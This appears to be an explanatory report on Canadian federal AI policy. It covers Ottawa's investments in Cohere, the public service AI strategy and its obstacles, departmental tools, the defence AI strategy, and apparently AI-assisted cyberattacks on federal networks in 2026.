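American firms owned nearly a third of the data centres in Canada in 2025 (Kasonga, *American firms own nearly a third of Canada's data centres*, Investigative Journalism Foundation, 2025). In "AI for All," the government called this kind of dependence "a strategic exposure Canada cannot afford to leave in place." It also acknowledged that American cloud companies would probably sell much of the AI compute Canadians use for the foreseeable future.

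### Ottawa's investments in Cohere

Cohere's federal funding shows how hard it is to keep public money in Canadian hands. In March 2025, the Government of Canada (2025) finalized up to $240 million for the Toronto company's $725-million compute project. Cohere would use the money to buy processing power from a new data centre belonging to CoreWeave, a New Jersey company, according to The Logic's *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere’s $725M Canadian AI compute plan*. CoreWeave's computers are in the Kitchener-Waterloo area, at a former BlackBerry site run by another American firm.

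Tusikov and Haggart questioned how this helped Canada's independence. They described the $240 million as a deal to improve the public service's operations, which doesn't match the government's announcement. They were right about CoreWeave, though. The arrangement let Cohere train its models in Canada but left an American company in charge of the machines. A small firm renting from the same data centre today would presumably qualify only for the fund's lower rate.

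On 29 October 2026, Carney announced that the government would next invest in Cohere itself, buying up to $1.6 billion of its shares alongside investors including Nvidia, Bell and the German company Schwarz Group. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) calls it a commercial investment, so taxpayers could make or lose money on it. At the $35.7-billion valuation in the headline of McIntyre's story on the deal, a $1.6-billion stake would be about 4.5 per cent of the company.

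That leaves Ottawa with a small share of a company that is becoming more international. Karadeglija (2026), in *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*, noted that Cohere had announced a merger with Germany's Aleph Alpha in April. The company promised to stay Canadian, and Potter (2026), in *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*, reported that the whole financing round could reach $7 billion.

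The sum is also hard to reconcile with Solomon's ranking of adoption and sovereignty. Ottawa's potential stake in one AI developer is larger than the regional and development-bank adoption money in "AI for All" combined. Much of that adoption money is repayable, so the comparison can't treat it as a giveaway.

The day before the Cohere announcement, Reevely, Smith and colleagues (2026) published *What business wants from the 2026 federal budget*, a review of more than 1,350 submissions to the House of Commons finance committee. Reevely also worked on the previous year's version, which counted just over 900 (The Logic, 2025). His name comes first in the 2026 byline, but any of the reporters could have covered the AI requests.

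Those requests came from many industries. Some groups wanted money for AI or help using it, and creative industries were worried about copyright. The submissions are lobbying documents, so they are better evidence of what people think will persuade the government than of what Canada needs. In 2026, people thought arguments about defence and sovereignty would persuade it. The national semiconductor council pointed out that military technology needs chips, and an association of Ontario municipalities and First Nations asked Ottawa to improve two provincial highways and count the cost toward its NATO commitments.

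## AI inside the federal government

The federal government was promoting AI to businesses before it had an overall plan for using the technology itself. Anita Anand, then president of the Treasury Board, invited experts to a roundtable in Gatineau on 27 May 2024 to advise her on such a plan. They spent much of the day discussing obstacles. Reevely reported five, and the strategy that followed in March 2025 addressed some of them much better than others.

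### The five obstacles

The first was trust. Cliff van der Linden, academic director of McMaster University's Digital Society Lab, argued that people who trust public institutions will also trust them with AI, much as they do with food safety. Reevely wrote, without citing a poll, that most Canadians don't trust most public institutions. If both are right, the problem is much bigger than AI. The government's answer was openness. Its *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* promised a public register of AI systems, notices when the government uses AI, ways for people to get an explanation or seek recourse, and identification of the uses of AI that the government would rule out.

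The government was also short thousands of technology workers, as Anand had acknowledged, and the strategy put the vacancy rate for digital jobs at 30 per cent. Valérie Pisano, who ran the Montreal AI institute Mila, said Canada had the talent but "it just might not go and work for the Canadian government," so Ottawa would need ways to use those people without hiring them. The strategy proposed more training and recruitment and, much as Pisano suggested, exchanges and partnerships with research centres. Four federal bodies were already working with Mila to recruit its students. In the first year, more than 31,000 public servants registered for basic AI courses, though these won't make many of them the specialists the government lacks.

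Reevely also reported that the government had so much technical debt, meaning old software it had put off replacing, that adding AI to it often wasn't worth the trouble. Officials proposed shared computing power, data systems and approved AI models so each department wouldn't have to build its own. This would help new projects more than old systems. It would also cost money, and Hemmadi (2025) pointed out in *The federal government is turning to AI to help it work better* that the strategy had no timelines or budgets. A year later, Shared Services Canada was still seeking funds for high-performance computing.

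Tony Gaffney, head of Toronto's Vector Institute, wanted the government to decide what to use AI for. He suggested improving productivity, or tackling a hard social problem such as predicting forest fires and limiting their effects. The government's strategy covered nearly everything, from better services to faster science, and let departments choose where to use AI. Each had to find three areas, programs or services with problems that AI had a good chance of solving.

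The fifth obstacle was the Privacy Act, which helps determine what personal information departments can put into AI models. Reevely gave 1985 as the year it passed, but Parliament passed it in 1982 and it took effect in 1983. Teresa Scassa called it "an antique," and Stephen Burt, the chief data officer, agreed and said early work on an overhaul had begun. The strategy praised Australia for regularly reviewing its privacy law but didn't mention Canada's. Officials promised only to clear up "ambiguities" about privacy and training data. This was the weakest of the five answers, and Bill C-36 wouldn't improve it because it replaces the private-sector law.

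### Jobs and rights

Hemmadi wrote The Logic's story on the strategy's launch, and he included two groups missing from Reevely's account of the roundtable: public service unions, which had warned that AI could eliminate jobs, and digital-rights advocates, who had argued that Canada lacked strong laws on how the government uses AI.

Ginette Petitpas Taylor, Anand's successor, told Hemmadi that AI was "not there to replace" public servants. The strategy also committed the government to working with unions on retraining. But the government was cutting its operating costs at the time, and within weeks the Liberals were campaigning on using AI to "improve service and reduce costs." Salaries are a large part of a department's operating costs, so the unions had good reason to want more than the minister's assurance.

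The advocates' complaint is harder to answer with a strategy, which isn't a law. AIDA wouldn't have helped, since it excluded federal institutions. The main protection is the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal rule that officials review every two years. The latest review added requirements for testing, monitoring and transparency. These are improvements, but the government can change the directive without a vote in Parliament.

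During the consultations, people also told officials they didn't want AI used in areas including hiring, criminal justice and decisions about who qualifies for social services. The government already does something close to the last of these.

### What departments already use

Reevely reported on 18 November 2025 that AI was helping the government sort and process applications for immigration and social benefits, citing a conference speech by Dominic Rochon, the chief information officer. According to the strategy, the immigration models look for routine applications that are clearly eligible, which leaves officers more time for complicated ones. The models had sped up more than seven million cases by early 2025. An applicant the model doesn't pick presumably waits longer for an officer, so a biased model could harm applicants without rejecting anyone.

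Fisheries and Oceans Canada also uses AI to look for marine mammals in satellite and drone images, and the RCMP uses it in investigations of human trafficking and child exploitation. The risks are very different, since a mistake might mean an inaccurate whale count in the first case but could point police at the wrong person in the second. Reevely listed these uses in a few sentences, without saying how well any of them worked.

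He also described CANChat, a chatbot that Shared Services Canada built for public servants who might otherwise use ChatGPT. It can handle Canadian details such as the 30 April tax deadline. It keeps data in Canada, and the agency doesn't use employees' questions to train it. CANChat hasn't replaced commercial products. Officials writing the public service strategy used Microsoft's Copilot for some of the work and estimated that AI had saved them about three weeks.

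### The made-in-Canada tool

In their budget of 4 November 2025, the Liberals promised another system, "a made-in-Canada AI tool that can be deployed across the federal government." Shared Services Canada would lead the project, with help from National Defence and the Communications Security Establishment, the federal agency for electronic intelligence and cybersecurity. The government wanted to keep its data in Canada and create business for Canadian technology companies.

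Reevely asked what the tool would do and learned that nobody had decided. Audrey Champoux, a spokesperson for Prime Minister Mark Carney, told him by email that "the tool may not even exist yet, depending on what the need will be." Canadian AI companies would help the government work out practical uses, and might then adapt an existing product to meet the needs Shared Services identified.

The government had decided on a Canadian tool for every department before deciding what the tool should do. Asking companies what is possible before writing a contract makes sense, but companies that help define the need have an interest in defining one they can meet.

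Cohere was the most likely candidate. It had signed an agreement that fall to let the government try its products, and Ottawa was already helping to pay for its compute. Its North platform lets customers build agents, AI systems that carry out digital tasks as well as producing text. Champoux said Cohere might help determine what the government needed, but that this too was undecided. Ottawa has since agreed to buy shares in Cohere, so if the company won the work, the government would be both a customer and a part-owner.

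The budget's examples of how departments would use AI were mostly vague. Shared Services wanted to do something specific, automating answers to common tech-support requests. But Justice Canada hoped to "streamline routine tasks," and Reevely described Transport Canada's plans as similarly "non-specific."

The tool's current status is unclear. The Government of Canada didn't mention it by name in a 2026 update on the strategy's first year. Shared Services was then developing "sovereign and agentic AI platform options," which could be the same project under a different name. The agency was also working on an online marketplace where departments could choose from approved AI models and tools, which suggests public servants will keep using several systems regardless of what happens to the made-in-Canada tool.

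### Rochon's flowers and Schaan's cleanup

Rochon told the conference that AI adoption in government was like "1,000 flowers blooming," and that even he didn't know what they all were. He also thought officials were too cautious. In a 3 November story, Reevely quoted him as saying that the government's guidelines and rules had "put a bit of a chill on people." Rochon accepted that AI had risks, such as biased tools and models that make things up.

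The two remarks seem to come from the same conference but appeared in separate stories two weeks apart. Someone who read only the first story would picture a timid public service, rather than the one overrun with AI that the second suggests. Both impressions could be accurate, since a specialist team may build its own model while another employee in the same building is afraid to open a chatbot.

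Mark Schaan, the top official under AI Minister Evan Solomon, was more worried about haste. He described an imaginary executive who comes back from a conference and tells colleagues they have to use AI now because everyone else is. Schaan wanted organizations to ask why they do a job the way they do before asking where technology fits. He was delighted that a large financial company had spent two years organizing its data before using AI on it.

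Rochon and Schaan didn't directly contradict each other, since Rochon also wanted to measure whether the tools improved productivity. But a manager who listened to both might not know whether to start experimenting or spend two years on spreadsheets. The strategy has the same problem. Officials wrote that they didn't want AI "at all costs," but also told every department to find three places to use it.

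The first-year update has some evidence for both men's views. Departments with better data were among those that moved faster, as Schaan would expect. Making teams register and assess their AI projects improved oversight but gave them more work, which was roughly Rochon's complaint.

The government's best example so far is GCtranslate, a translation tool that fits Schaan's advice. The federal Translation Bureau had a clear problem, the constant need to work in English and French, and an archive of eight billion words for training. After a trial in seven institutions, the bureau began a wider rollout in April 2026 that is supposed to reach 43 institutions and about 270,000 users. By contrast, the made-in-Canada tool had no defined problem or obvious data set when Reevely wrote about it.

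### The register

Rochon did not know about all of the government's AI projects, and his remedy was a register of them. Reevely reported in November 2025 that officials were compiling it. The government launched the register that month and consulted the public on improvements between January and March 2026.

Rochon wanted the register to show which tools existed and whether they were working, while the strategy described it as a way for the public to see what data a system uses, how officials trained it and how they protect privacy. A register can serve both purposes, but listing a tool doesn't show whether it saves time.

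Under the strategy, it was also never meant to include AI built into other software, or systems that government policy prevents officials from disclosing. The strategy promised some other form of oversight for systems that have to stay secret, which may include those that digital-rights advocates would most like to examine.

The overlap that the register is supposed to reduce is easy to find. Employment and Social Development Canada has an internal chatbot called EVA Chat. More than 13,000 employees sent it over two million prompts in its first year. Global Affairs Canada has a separate chatbot for exporters, called Eva.

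### The military's plan

National Defence had its own AI strategy a year before the rest of the public service. Reevely wrote about it on 5 December 2023, while the department was still finishing it, so his story covers what the military needed rather than the commitments it eventually made.

Most of the uses Reevely described were mundane. Bill Blair, then defence minister, listed logistics, intelligence, surveillance and training in a written statement. Michael Smith, a military lawyer in the reserves and an executive at the venture capital fund One9, imagined software that would track how often an artillery gun had fired and alert someone to inspect the barrel. Eliot Pence described swarms of cheap drones that could adjust when some of them were shot down. Canada opposes fully autonomous lethal weapons, but Reevely noted that such swarms might be allowed if people chose the targets. Smith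 and Pence both worked for firms that stood to gain from military spending on technology, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm somewhat.

The story is more persuasive on purchasing. A defence program called IDEaS pays companies to solve military problems, and had given the Toronto firm Ecopia AI a $5.8-million trial of software that interprets images. But the program had no final stage in which the military bought what worked, so companies had to go through the ordinary purchasing system. Daniel Araya of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, said that system was built for "bullets, tanks, hardware." He advised picking one specialty, such as Arctic surveillance, and becoming very good at it.

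Blair launched the strategy on 7 March 2024. According to DND/CAF's *DM/CDS Message* (2024), a note to staff from the heads of the department and the armed forces, AI would help rebuild the forces, develop new capabilities and keep Canada able to operate with its allies. The work includes identifying and fielding the AI the military needs and creating a culture that supports it. The main commitment, in DND/CAF's *Foreword from the Deputy Minister and the Chief of the Defence Staff*, is for the military and its civilian department to become "AI enabled by 2030."

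That phrase is broad enough to cover both drone swarms and a good payroll chatbot. The date is easier to check, and Reevely's reporting gives reason to doubt it. The military began upgrading infantry soldiers' communications equipment in 2005 and still hadn't finished when he wrote, 18 years later. The department can adopt software more quickly than that, but only if it speeds up its purchasing.

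### AI-assisted attacks on federal networks

A series of cyberattacks in late 2026 affected "a few" departments, including National Defence, according to Defence Minister David McGuinty. Reevely (2026) summarized the first official announcements in a 1 December briefing, *AI-assisted cyberattacks hit Canadian government networks*. He reported that the government had noticed "unauthorized activity" in its networks over several weeks and might take some websites and services offline to strengthen their defences. At least one breach had affected a system for managing permits to trade in controlled goods, such as weapons.

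The briefing is accurate on the main points, but its headline is more definite than the evidence supports. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) says the activity "appears to be" the work of attackers using AI tools. Anand, by then foreign affairs minister, used the same qualification. Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026) also says that the department learned of the breach on 25 November and had the permit system running again by 28 November, dates that Reevely left out.

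Reevely noted in his talking point that the federal cybersecurity agency had warned in September about AI agents targeting public websites, including the government's own. The agency had issued a fuller advisory in November, so the attacks were not a complete surprise.

The briefing doesn't give the scale of the breach, which became clearer that day. *Canada targeted in cyberattack, PM Carney says some data compromised* (Caruso-Moro, 2026) reported that Carney confirmed "some data compromise" on Tuesday morning. The government then said the permit-system breach had affected about 4,600 people and organizations and 125,000 documents. BNN Bloomberg's *Cybersecurity centre reports no new breaches from apparent attack on federal networks* (2026) reported that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had found no other loss of data by 3 December. Officials had taken the military's recruitment site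 offline as a precaution.

Reevely's briefing links to his Big Read of 12 May on the underlying problem, which focuses on Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software. In *Anthropic’s Mythos cracked software open like an egg. It’s just the beginning*, Reevely (2026) reported that such models were finding flaws faster than developers could fix them. The people he featured include Anthony Hu of Kitchener, Ont., who works for a cybersecurity company. Mythos had found a weakness in that company's code.

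Neither official statement named an AI model, and Reevely didn't suggest that the attackers had used Mythos. But the chief information officer's office described a similar danger, saying that many of the weaknesses were already well known and that AI helped attackers find and use them sooner. Carney said this was why the government had to suspend services so quickly. The government has used machine learning for defence since 2017, in a system that scans more than a billion files a year for malicious software.
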